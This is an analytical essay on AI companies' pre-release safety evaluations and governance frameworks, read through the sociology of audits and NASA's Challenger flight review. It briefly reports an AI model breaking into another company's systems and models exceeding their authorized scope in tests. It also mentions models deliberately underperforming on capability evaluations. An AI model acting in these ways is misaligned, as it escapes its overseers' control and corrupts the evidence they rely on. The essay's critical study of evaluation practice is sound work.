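# Safety evaluations as tools for internal consensus in AI companies

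## How an AI developer decides to release a model

Developers of large AI models test them for dangerous abilities and behavior before releasing them. The skill that lets a model repair a program can also let it break into one, and a model that helps a biology student with lab work might also help someone grow a pathogen. Three of the leading developers, OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), have each published a policy on what they test for and what they will do about the results.

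Safety evaluations help a company find out whether a model is dangerous. They also give colleagues who disagree about a launch a score to cite, and they leave a record of who approved the release and on what evidence.

### Basic terms

A safety evaluation is a structured test for abilities or tendencies in a model that could lead to harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, describes a set of tests on making a biological weapon. Domain experts wrote questions about five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, including questions about troubleshooting the laboratory work.

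Red-teaming is more open-ended. People or programs try to make a model fail or misbehave, using any method they can find. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers several months of access to successive versions. The testers spoke 45 languages between them, according to the company's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which protections a model's test results require before training or release continues. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets several capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra protections. A model crosses one of these thresholds if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

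Safeguards are protections such as refusals, filters, monitoring and restricted access. Shortly before releasing its GPT-6 Astra model in 2026, OpenAI announced that only a group of testers would at first be able to use the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests. OpenAI (2026) published the card for GPT-6 Astra with the model on September 3, 2026, and continued to amend it. In a note dated September 22, for example, the company reported that it had since updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its makers intend.

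### A launch at OpenAI, on paper

OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023 and used version 2, dated April 15, 2025, for its 2026 launches. That version may soon be replaced. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already under way as models neared or reached the framework's most serious levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still follows version 2's categories and levels.

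The framework covers only severe harm, by which OpenAI means an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running into the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI may not deploy it without sufficient safeguards. A model at the "Critical" level could create an unprecedented kind of danger, so it also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

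The process starts with automated tests, which OpenAI runs on every model the framework covers. For each test, the company sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. The testers try to draw out as much of the model's ability as an attacker could. They use its highest settings, the best available supporting software, and a variant that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker might get past the refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to draw out the model's abilities. If the automated tests leave doubt, the company can order a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.

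*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

Outsiders also take part, often on a tight schedule. The biosecurity organization SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered preliminary findings four days later and its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model publicly on November 17. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with its separate biological filters switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every one. The variants with full production safeguards had refused all along, so ordinary users would probably never have encountered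 the weakness, but the test led to a second layer of defense in case the filters fail.

OpenAI's staff compile the automated test results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive. OpenAI calls for "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were, rather than on the scores alone.

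The release decision depends heavily on the rule-out, a finding that a model is below a threshold. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, some tests can help rule a threshold out but cannot establish that a model has reached it. For example, if a test covers only the easier parts of building a weapon, a model that fails without deliberately underperforming is very unlikely to manage the whole job, but a model that passes may or may not manage it. OpenAI has therefore sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because the company could not show otherwise. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, which was then unreleased, and that it was pausing internal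 work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

A rule-out is therefore very useful to a company in a hurry, because staff have to write a Safeguards Report only if a model is over a threshold. The report lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, matches each with protections, gives evidence of how well those protections work, and estimates the remaining risk. The advisory group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other terms.

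OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the competitor's.

The advisory group only makes recommendations. "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, decides whether to launch and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can make decisions without the group's participation. The Safety and Security Committee of the board of directors oversees Leadership and can review decisions and demand reports. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course. A launch can therefore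 go ahead over the advisory group's objection, and only the board would then have a written power to stop it.

For major launches, OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of its testing, the results in each category and its reasons for deploying, with any redactions it thinks necessary. Employees can also ask for a summary of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits on highly sensitive information.

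Version 2 is mostly about public release. OpenAI has since added an earlier check, and its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists among the new protections an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's counterpart is the Responsible Scaling Policy. By the time version 3 took effect in February 2026, the company's tests had become less and less able to rule out dangers. Anthropic's own researchers run most of the tests, with some help from outside specialists. Under version 2, of October 2024, the chief executive decided on releases jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who makes sure the company follows the policy. Either could in principle hold up a launch by withholding agreement. They had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial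 stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. Under the policy, neither the board nor the trust had a set vote on individual launches, although a board can always replace a chief executive.

In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic loosened its earlier promise to hold a model back until specified safeguards were ready, and put more weight on disclosure. Besides a system card for each model, it now commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months, assessing how much risk its models pose as a group, and to seeking outside review of some of these reports.

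Google DeepMind works under its Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version appeared in September 2025. The laboratory runs "early warning evaluations" to raise an alarm before a model reaches a capability threshold, which it calls a "Critical Capability Level". If a model does reach one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Google then releases the model only if the appropriate governance body finds the case adequate. The February 2025 version gave examples of such bodies, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. A committee can therefore stop a launch, but the framework names no individual with final authority and sets out no procedure for overruling the committee. Google publishes model cards, its equivalent of system cards, and for some of its most capable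 models a separate report on the framework's tests.

OpenAI is the most explicit of the three about who may overrule whom, so its process is the easiest to compare with what later happened. Google's is the hardest for an outsider to follow. On paper, the people who run the tests at all three companies cannot stop a launch on their own authority and have to persuade somebody else with the results.

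### Who has to be satisfied

Safety staff have the most direct interest in whether the model is dangerous, so they need tests that can give bad results as well as good ones. OpenAI describes the aim as "high precision and high recall", meaning few false alarms and few misses.

Product teams have no formal role in OpenAI's framework, but they presumably want test results in time for the launch and, if the results are bad, a fault they can fix. The framework makes some allowance for these interests. The advisory group is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explained that it was automating the tests partly because it had begun to improve its models more often and needed testing that could keep up.

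An executive has to decide whether to release a model and defend that decision later. A threshold for test results helps because it turns a vague worry into a question with a recorded answer. Board members mostly know a model through management's reports, so they need test results that let them judge whether management has followed its own rules.

Developers use safety results to sell their models to customers, who want a product they can rely on. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI told users that they could delegate tasks "with greater confidence", and cited a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authorized scope. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in 0%. This is probably a real improvement. But OpenAI devised the test itself, after one of its models had broken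 into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and a score of zero on one test does not mean that the behavior will never occur in use.

Governments want evidence that a company has met its legal duties, and increasingly they want to see a model early. The legal definition of serious harm is much broader than the one in OpenAI's own framework. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has to consider risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It must also write down why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and what might invalidate that judgment.

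Governments can also change a launch without making a formal finding. Before releasing the GPT-5.6 models in 2026, OpenAI showed US officials its plans and the models' capabilities. The company had rated the models High in two categories and judged its safeguards sufficient, but at the government's request it began with a preview limited to a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it shared with the government.

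These groups look at much the same test results but want different things from them. A safety researcher may learn something new about the model from a low score on a dangerous-capability test. Or nobody may learn anything new, but the score may still allow a product team to keep its launch date and an executive to approve the release. It is hard to tell which happened from the published documents alone, because the system card would look similar either way. To judge how much developers learn about risk from their evaluations, and how much the evaluations help these groups agree, one has to look at what people knew before particular launches were evaluated and what they did differently once the results came in.

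## What checks do for an organization besides finding problems

Long before AI companies ran safety evaluations, sociologists studied budgets, audits, inspections and safety plans. Several argued that organizations keep up such checks even when the checks reveal little, because people benefit from them in other ways. For AI launches, the most important of these benefits are building confidence, settling disputes and assigning accountability. Unfortunately, a check can provide all three even if it is bad at finding problems.

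### Building confidence

A check builds confidence when it makes people more willing to go ahead. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan gave the classic account of why an organization might want this for its own sake in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They asked why modern organizations have so many departments, policies and procedures when researchers kept finding that daily work did not follow them. Their answer was legitimacy, meaning that other people accept the organization as proper and competent, whereas the usual explanation was that formal procedures make complicated work efficient. A company without safety rules and a safety department looks negligent, even if they would not have prevented any accidents, so companies set them up. Meyer and Rowan called shared beliefs about what a well-run organization must have "myths". These beliefs may be true, but people take them for granted.

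They expected legitimacy to matter most where output is hard to judge. People judge a high school by its teachers' credentials and its curriculum because they can't inspect a graduate the way a buyer inspects a car. AI safety seems similarly hard to judge, because a safety team's job is mostly to prevent rare events, and customers can't see the events it prevents.

Procedures that an organization adopts for legitimacy may get in the way of its work. Inspecting the work closely would then only make public "a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". Meyer and Rowan thought that organizations avoid this through decoupling, a gap between their formal procedures and how they make decisions. Managers leave the procedures in place, let staff sort things out informally, and avoid data that would expose the gap. Hospitals, for example, try to ignore their cure rates. Everyone assumes that everyone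 else is competent and acting in good faith, and outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees usually go along. In an AI company, decoupling would mean that executives had already made the launch decision on other grounds, even though the company had a full set of tests, reports and committees.

Meyer and Rowan's paper is theoretical. They proposed experiments, such as testing whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections, but reported no results. One of their predictions also fits AI developers rather badly. They expected organizations of this kind to minimize evaluation, because evaluating people implies that they might not be doing their jobs. But the leading AI developers test a great deal and publish many of the results, including some unflattering ones. These tests are either real attempts to learn about the models or what Meyer and Rowan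 called ceremonial inspection, which looks like checking but has few consequences.

Martha Feldman and James March argued in 1981 that organizations also gather information for reasons besides making decisions. *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (Eight to Late, 2012), a summary of their paper, describes how managers often ask for reports and do not read them, request more information before using what they have, or act first and receive the information later. Some of this comes from overload, but Feldman and March thought that much of it was a signal. People admire rational decisions, so a manager with a thick file seems competent and the decision seems sound, even if nobody has used the file.

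They also allowed for a more innocent explanation, which is monitoring. A company that tracks its sales against targets will ignore most of the figures until one requires action. Similarly, an AI developer may run dozens of tests on every model and never act on most of the scores. This does not by itself mean the tests are ceremonial, since the developer may be watching for a score that looks wrong.

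Plans can reassure people as well. The sociologist Lee Clarke studied official plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating the area around a nuclear power plant and protecting civilians in a nuclear war. Nobody had enough experience of such events to know whether the plans would work. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke called them "fantasy documents" and argued that they served largely to persuade the public that experts had the danger under control. A developer's plan for containing a model far more capable than any yet built could be a fantasy document in this sense, even if the people who wrote it were sincere.

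### Settling disputes

A check settles a dispute when the people who disagree accept its result, even if some privately still think otherwise. Numbers are particularly good for this. The historian Theodore Porter thought that distrust was at least as important in leading social scientists to take up statistics as the more commonly cited wish to be like physicists. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), he restated the thesis of his earlier book, *Trust in Numbers*, that strangers and rivals ask for rules that leave as little as possible to anybody's discretion because they cannot rely on each other's judgment as members of a close-knit group can.

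One of Porter's examples is cost-benefit analysis, which was developed by public engineers, especially in the US Army, as opponents challenged their projects. A 1936 law allowed the Army Corps of Engineers to build a flood-control project only if it found that the benefits would exceed the costs. Power companies and railroads, which did not want competition from public dams and canals, sent representatives to Congress to challenge the Corps' estimates of freight, savings and interest rates. They rarely won, but the Corps had to explain its methods in more and more detail.

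The Corps also fought with another federal agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, over which of them should build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the choice depend on how the dam's benefits divided between flood control, the Corps' responsibility, and irrigation, the Bureau's. The agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fighting lasted more than a decade. Only uniform methods seemed able to prevent another such fight, and the government increasingly brought in academic economists to apply them.

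Measurement could not settle the Kings River dispute because the two sides had not agreed beforehand on how to measure. A safety score has the same limitation. If safety staff and product staff agree on a test and a passing score before anyone sees the results, the losing side has to accept the outcome or openly break the agreement. If they choose the test afterwards, each side can probably find one that supports its position.

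Experts who rely on numbers have to give up some of their judgment in return for credibility. In the 1920s and 1930s, some leading American accountants argued that figures alone are often misleading and that the public would do better to rely on professional opinion. They largely failed, because regulators feared that investors would lose confidence in accounts without standard categories. Porter also found that some disciplines had narrowed their subject matter to suit their statistical methods. An AI company could similarly argue about the dangers for which it has a benchmark and neglect the others. The "holistic judgment" that OpenAI asks of its advisory group guards against this, but it also restores some of the discretion that numbers were meant to remove.

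### Assigning accountability

A check assigns accountability when it leaves a record of who approved what and on what evidence. The clearest example is sign-off, in which a named person or body formally approves a launch.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, is probably the best-known critic of checks that produce such records and little else. In *The Audit Explosion* (1994) and *The Audit Society* (1997), he described how auditing spread from company accounts to much of British public life. Auditors can rarely examine all of an organization's work, so they examine its systems for controlling that work. They ask whether a procedure exists, whether staff have documented it, and whether the right person has signed. An organization can then satisfy them by becoming easy to audit, even if it does its work badly. Power called such audits "rituals of verification" because people take comfort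 from the performance of checking. The equivalent at an AI company would be a reviewer who confirms that staff ran every test on the list but never asks whether those tests could have caught a dangerous model.

The record becomes especially valuable when something goes wrong. Meyer and Rowan noted that managers whose plans fail can use economic analyses the company commissioned to show that they acted prudently, even if nobody read or believed the analyses. Feldman and March thought that managers gather more information than they can use partly because they expect others to second-guess them. Later, writing on risk management, Power worried that professionals were diverting effort from managing the risk itself to protecting themselves from blame.

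Fear of blame can also make a check less informative. American auditors generally did not tell investors whether they thought a company was financially sound, although this would often have been helpful. Porter explains that announcing that a client was close to bankruptcy would have been awkward, and a favorable opinion that proved wrong could have led to lawsuits, so it was safer to report standard figures. An evaluator at an AI company might likewise report a score and leave out a worry that is harder to defend.

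Writing in The Independent on the day *The Audit Explosion* came out, Power said that society needs audits, "often very demanding ones", and that fraud and waste tend to flourish without strict outside oversight. Power objected that Britain had let a narrow idea of audit displace other kinds of accountability, including face-to-face ones. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2021) adds that auditing does not inherently subvert value and may even enhance it. So a record of who approved a launch may make people more careful or give them an excuse, depending largely on whether the approver has to answer for the outcome or only for following the procedure.

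### Confidence without evidence

A check can satisfy everybody and find nothing. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) names this problem in assurance, which is activity meant to justify confidence that a system is safe. A test's probative value is how far its result should change a reasonable person's belief about risk. Probative blindness occurs when people take confidence from a safety activity that does not warrant it.

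Rae and Alexander found examples both in past accidents and in everyday safety work. The accidents are somewhat unreliable evidence, because any earlier reassurance looks unfounded after a disaster, and hardly anyone investigates an equally weak check on a system that happened to be safe. Probative blindness differs from what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept repeated warning signs because no disaster has followed. Probative blindness can occur without any earlier warnings, even the first time a company runs a test.

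A made-up example shows how much evidence a pass provides. Suppose that one in ten of a company's new models is dangerous, and that its weak test passes 95% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 models, 900 are safe, and 855 of these pass. The other 100 are dangerous, and 80 of these pass. So 80 of the 935 models that pass, or 8.6%, are dangerous, which is only slightly below the 10% risk before the test. A strong test that also passes 95% of safe models but only 10% of dangerous ones would pass 865 models, of which 10, or 1.2%, are dangerous.

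Suppose that each launch brings in 20 (the unit does not matter) and that launching a dangerous model causes a loss of 100. A company that launches everything can expect 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 10 per model. If it launches only the models that pass the weak test, it gains 20 on 93.5% of all models and loses 100 on the 8% of all models that are dangerous but pass, so it can expect 18.7 − 8 = 10.7. The weak test is therefore worth 0.7 per model, before the cost of running it. With the strong test, the company can expect 17.3 − 1 = 16.3, so the strong test is worth 6.3.

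| | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Expected result per model | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% (untested) | – | 10 | – |
| Weak test | 8.6% | 31% | 10.7 | 0.7 |
| Strong test | 1.2% | 67% | 16.3 | 6.3 |

These values apply only if the company holds back the models that fail. If it launches them anyway, it can expect 10 per model with either test, so neither test adds value to the launch decision.

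This can happen without anyone being cynical. If launching a dangerous model would lose the company 100, a launch that brings in 20 is worth making if the chance of danger is below 20%. If the launch brought in 40, the limit would be 40%. A model that fails the weak test has a 31% chance of being dangerous, so in the second case a company that calculated correctly would launch it anyway and would have no reason to run the weak test. The strong test would still be useful, because a model that fails it has a 67% chance of being dangerous, which is above the limit.

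A company that misreads a weak test can end up worse off than one with no test. Suppose again that each launch brings in 20, and that extra monitoring would cost 3 per launch and halve the expected loss. For a company with no test, monitoring would cut the expected loss by 5, so it pays for the monitoring and can expect 12 per model. Another company runs the weak test, holds back the models that fail, and treats every pass as if it came from the strong test. It believes that the remaining risk is 1.2% and that monitoring would cut the expected loss by only 0.6, so it goes without. It can expect 10.7 per model, which is 1.3 less than the company with no test, because of probative blindness.

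The real figures for AI models are unknown. The hardest to estimate is the share of dangerous models that would pass a test, because developers have few models to try it on that everyone agrees are dangerous.

### The argument that evaluations mostly confirm

The theories suggest an argument against developers' safety evaluations, parts of which recent critics have made. It goes roughly like this:

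1. A developer gains from launching its models, and the people who test them mostly work for the developer or depend on it for access.
2. The developer largely decides which tests to run, how long they take and what counts as a pass.
3. As a result, the tests tend to confirm that a model is ready, and few dangerous models would fail them.
4. A pass on such a test is weak evidence of safety.
5. Colleagues, executives and outsiders become more confident anyway.
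6. So the evaluations do more to clear the way for launches than to reduce risk.

The first two premises are broadly true of the leading developers, although governments and outside testers have some influence. The fourth follows from the arithmetic above. The argument depends most on the third, which Williams and Scurrell (2026) assert outright in *The Watchtower Imperative*, writing that developers' evaluations are "scoped to confirm launch readiness rather than maximize failure discovery". They blame the commercial incentive to deploy and competition that shortens the time for adversarial testing. They add that internal red teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who look for the failures they can imagine. A prompt that a security researcher would recognize as manipulation may seem like harmless conversation to a child.

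But Williams and Scurrell do not test the claim about scoping. Much of their evidence is a list of harms, such as a voice assistant telling a ten-year-old in 2021 to touch a coin to a live plug. Such cases show that developers missed something, but a company trying hard to find failures would also miss some. OpenAI's rules for drawing out a model's full abilities, and its caution when it could not rule out a danger, also count somewhat against the third premise, though a critic who believes in decoupling will give written rules little weight.

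As a remedy, Williams and Scurrell want independent outsiders to evaluate models, citing aviation, medicines and financial auditing as precedents. Independence would weaken the first two premises, but Power's work on auditing suggests that it is not enough, because an independent audit can also be a ritual.

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) lends some support to the fifth premise, although it is about AI systems in everyday use rather than launch tests. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that an organization can keep human oversight in name while losing the ability to scrutinize its systems' recommendations, for instance because reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. They also describe "uncertainty laundering", in which weakly supported AI outputs lose their caveats on the way into a polished document. A test result could plausibly lose its caveats in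 the same way between an evaluator's notes and an executive's summary. They call their article a perspective piece and do not estimate how common these problems are. Interviews with AI practitioners are better evidence of that.

If executives would have launched the model anyway, false reassurance did not cause the launch, and the evaluations were wasteful rather than dangerous. To show that an evaluation did harm, a critic has to find someone who, without the test, would have objected, delayed the launch or paid for more protection.

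### Why agreement and rare refusals can be useful

Even a check that finds nothing may be worth doing if it helps people agree. A launch depends on many people to build filters, watch for misuse and deal with regulators, and they will probably do this better if they trust the plan and each other. Meyer and Rowan defended ceremony on similar grounds, writing that the confidence it creates "is in no way fraudulent", because people who publicly commit themselves to an organization also work behind the scenes to make things turn out well. The decade of fighting over the Kings River shows how much trouble the lack of an agreed procedure can cause. A published number also gives outsiders something specific to challenge, as the railroads and power companies challenged the Corps' estimates.

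This is a good defense when it matters more that everyone follows the same plan than which plan they follow. Judging whether a model is dangerous is different. If everyone agrees that a dangerous model is safe, the agreement makes things worse, because the people who might have raised the alarm have stopped looking for problems.

A test that rarely stops a launch may also be working well, because it gives teams a reason to fix problems before testing. In the example above, suppose teams expect the strong test and fix nine out of ten dangerous models in advance. Only 1% of the models tested would then be dangerous. Even if the company launched every model, it could expect 19 per model, compared with 10 before, leaving aside the cost of the fixes. Out of 1,000 models, the test would now catch only 9 dangerous ones, along with about 50 safe ones, so judging it by those results alone would greatly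 underrate it.

This deterrence is fragile, though. Because most failures are now false alarms, a model that fails has only a 15% chance of being dangerous, which is below the 20% limit. An executive who considered that model on its own would be right to launch it. But if executives do this regularly, teams will learn that failing has no consequences and will stop fixing problems. For deterrence to last, the company has to hold back some models it would rather launch. This is a good reason to set the rule in advance, and perhaps to have someone other than the executive enforce it.

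A check can also lead to a fix without blocking a launch, as SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra did. Counting only blocked launches would miss what that test achieved.

If teams adjust a model until it passes without removing the danger, more dangerous models will pass and the test will gradually become weaker. A long run of passes could come from deterrence, from this kind of training to the test, or from a test that was always too easy. Distinguishing these explanations requires looking at earlier versions of the model and at what the team changed.

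### Four questions about a launch

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any launch. The first is who had to be persuaded. Safety staff may run a test simply to inform themselves, or the result may have to persuade a reluctant board, a government or worried colleagues. The less these people trust the company's judgment, the more they will want a number or an outsider's report. If everyone already agreed, the test cannot have settled a dispute, although it may still have found something or left a useful record.

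However good it is, a safety test contributes nothing to a launch decision if no result would have stopped the launch. If the company chose the passing score after seeing the results, it could have chosen one that suited it. The best evidence that it didn't is a threshold it published in advance or, failing that, a dated internal document. Even then, the test is a real check only if a dangerous model could realistically have failed it.

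Another question is whether the evaluation changed anyone's beliefs or plans. Changes of plan are easier to see because they result in a delay, a narrower release or a new safeguard. But a pass on the strong test lowers the estimated risk from 10% to 1.2% without changing the launch plan, so one also needs to know what people expected before the results came in. Internal messages and early drafts are the most useful evidence of this, when they become public. A company's own later account is weaker evidence because the company has an interest in appearing to have decided rationally.

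Sign-off also affects who is blamed after a bad launch. The people who approved the launch may have to answer for the harm, or they may be able to point to a completed procedure. An executive who overruled objections will find it hard to claim ignorance if the record includes them. If the record contains only approvals, the executive can say that everyone agreed, and the people who had doubts may share the blame.

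## Challenger and Nimrod: safety reviews that reassured before a disaster

AI companies rarely publish what their staff said to each other before a launch. The records of two aerospace disasters are much fuller, because official inquiries questioned the people involved and read their memos. The Space Shuttle Challenger had passed every level of its flight review before it broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. A Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), had a signed safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, killing all 14 people on board.

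### How NASA approved a launch

NASA approved each shuttle flight through a four-level Flight Readiness Review. At Level IV, the contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready. NASA's project managers reviewed the certificates at Level III, and the shuttle program manager in Houston did so at Level II. The head of space flight at NASA headquarters chaired the final review, Level I, about two weeks before launch. A management team then met the day before launch to hear any new concerns.

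The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Both had known for years about trouble with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), or Rogers Commission, found that NASA had followed its review procedure for Challenger's last flight. The paperwork was several inches thick but did not mention the O-ring problem.

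### How O-ring damage became acceptable

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint, and the designers expected hot gas to reach neither. But in a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened slightly under load instead of closing, which could prevent the backup O-ring from sealing. In a January 1979 memo, Marshall engineers called Thiokol's defense of the design "completely unacceptable". Thiokol thought the effect was small, and the design did not change.

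At the end of 1982, Marshall accepted that the backup might not work and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. A NASA rule required a backup for such parts, so headquarters waived it in March 1983, a week before the next flight. Many managers still believed that the backup would work in all but extreme cases.

NASA recovered the boosters from the sea after almost every flight, and engineers took them apart and measured any damage. They found damage in the field joints, which crews assembled at the launch site, and in the joints around the nozzle. The commission traced how the reviews dealt with this damage.

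| Flight | What engineers found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a field-joint O-ring | Nobody reported it to the next Level I review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Level I approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion" |
| January 1985 | Soot had blown past the primary O-ring in two field joints, on the coldest launch so far (53°F) | Level I received a one-page chart that called the risk acceptable |
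| April 1985 | A primary O-ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed, and gas had eroded the backup | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |
| October 1985 | Soot past the primary O-ring in two field joints | Nobody mentioned it at the next Level I review |

Reviewers set a limit for O-ring damage only after they had seen it. Thiokol calculated that jets of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring, and showed in the laboratory that an O-ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. This margin of about 5% held only if the primary O-ring sealed. On the April 1985 flight, a primary O-ring failed to seal and lost 0.171 inches.

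Marshall concluded that the leak test before that flight had missed a bad seal, and it raised the test pressure. But both Thiokol and Marshall knew that the test could blow holes in the putty that protected the O-rings from hot gas. Marshall raised the pressure in the nozzle joints twice, and the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%, so the test meant to show that the seals were good was probably contributing to burn damage.

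Warnings also became milder as they moved up the hierarchy. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol told Marshall in a detailed analysis that low temperature made leaks past the primary O-ring more likely. The version for the shuttle projects office was 18 pages long, and the one-page chart for Level I left out temperature. Later that year, Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint that never reached Levels I and II, although NASA's rules required him to report it.

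In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. When the commission asked Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, Marshall staff marked the problem closed, which Mulloy later called an error.

### The night before the launch

On January 27, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at launch time the next morning would be about 26°F. They arranged a teleconference with Marshall and the launch site in Florida, which began in earnest at 8:45 p.m. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, presented the engineers' conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

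The engineers' evidence was incomplete. Cold rubber is stiffer and slower to fill a gap, and the coldest flight had the worst soot. But somebody pointed out that soot had also blown past an O-ring at 75°F. When NASA asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

NASA already had better evidence in its files. The managers on the call compared temperatures only for flights with heat damage to the field joints, which showed no clear pattern. The pattern is obvious when all the flights are included. The joints were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage.

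George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" at Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that the shuttle might have to wait until April. Hardy's unwillingness to overrule Thiokol gave the company something close to a veto, so the easiest way for NASA to launch was for Thiokol to change its mind.

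Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior executive present, then said it was time for a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers decided to recommend launching. They had no new test results, but Mason recalled that they gave more weight to an old test in which a badly cut O-ring still sealed.

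Lund later said he changed his mind because the burden of proof had shifted. Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. He testified that this was reversed that evening: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Thiokol couldn't prove it. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that nobody could have met this standard. Most of the joints held even on the fatal flight, so a proof that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong.

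At about 11 p.m. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, read out the new recommendation. The senior Marshall manager in Florida asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed and faxed it. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept objecting in person. He told the NASA managers that if something went wrong, he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry.

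The fax reassured people who had missed the argument. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard at 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed the launch. He told the commission that he had not warned anyone higher up because he had seen a document signed by Kilminster indicating that the cold would not matter. Mulloy had telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the Level II manager, shortly before midnight about the ships that would recover the boosters. Mulloy did not mention the O-rings, because he regarded them as a Level III issue that Thiokol and Marshall had resolved.

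The review was very effective at producing agreement. The experts began the evening divided and ended it with a unanimous recommendation, a signature and no recorded dissent.

### Did the managers know what they were risking?

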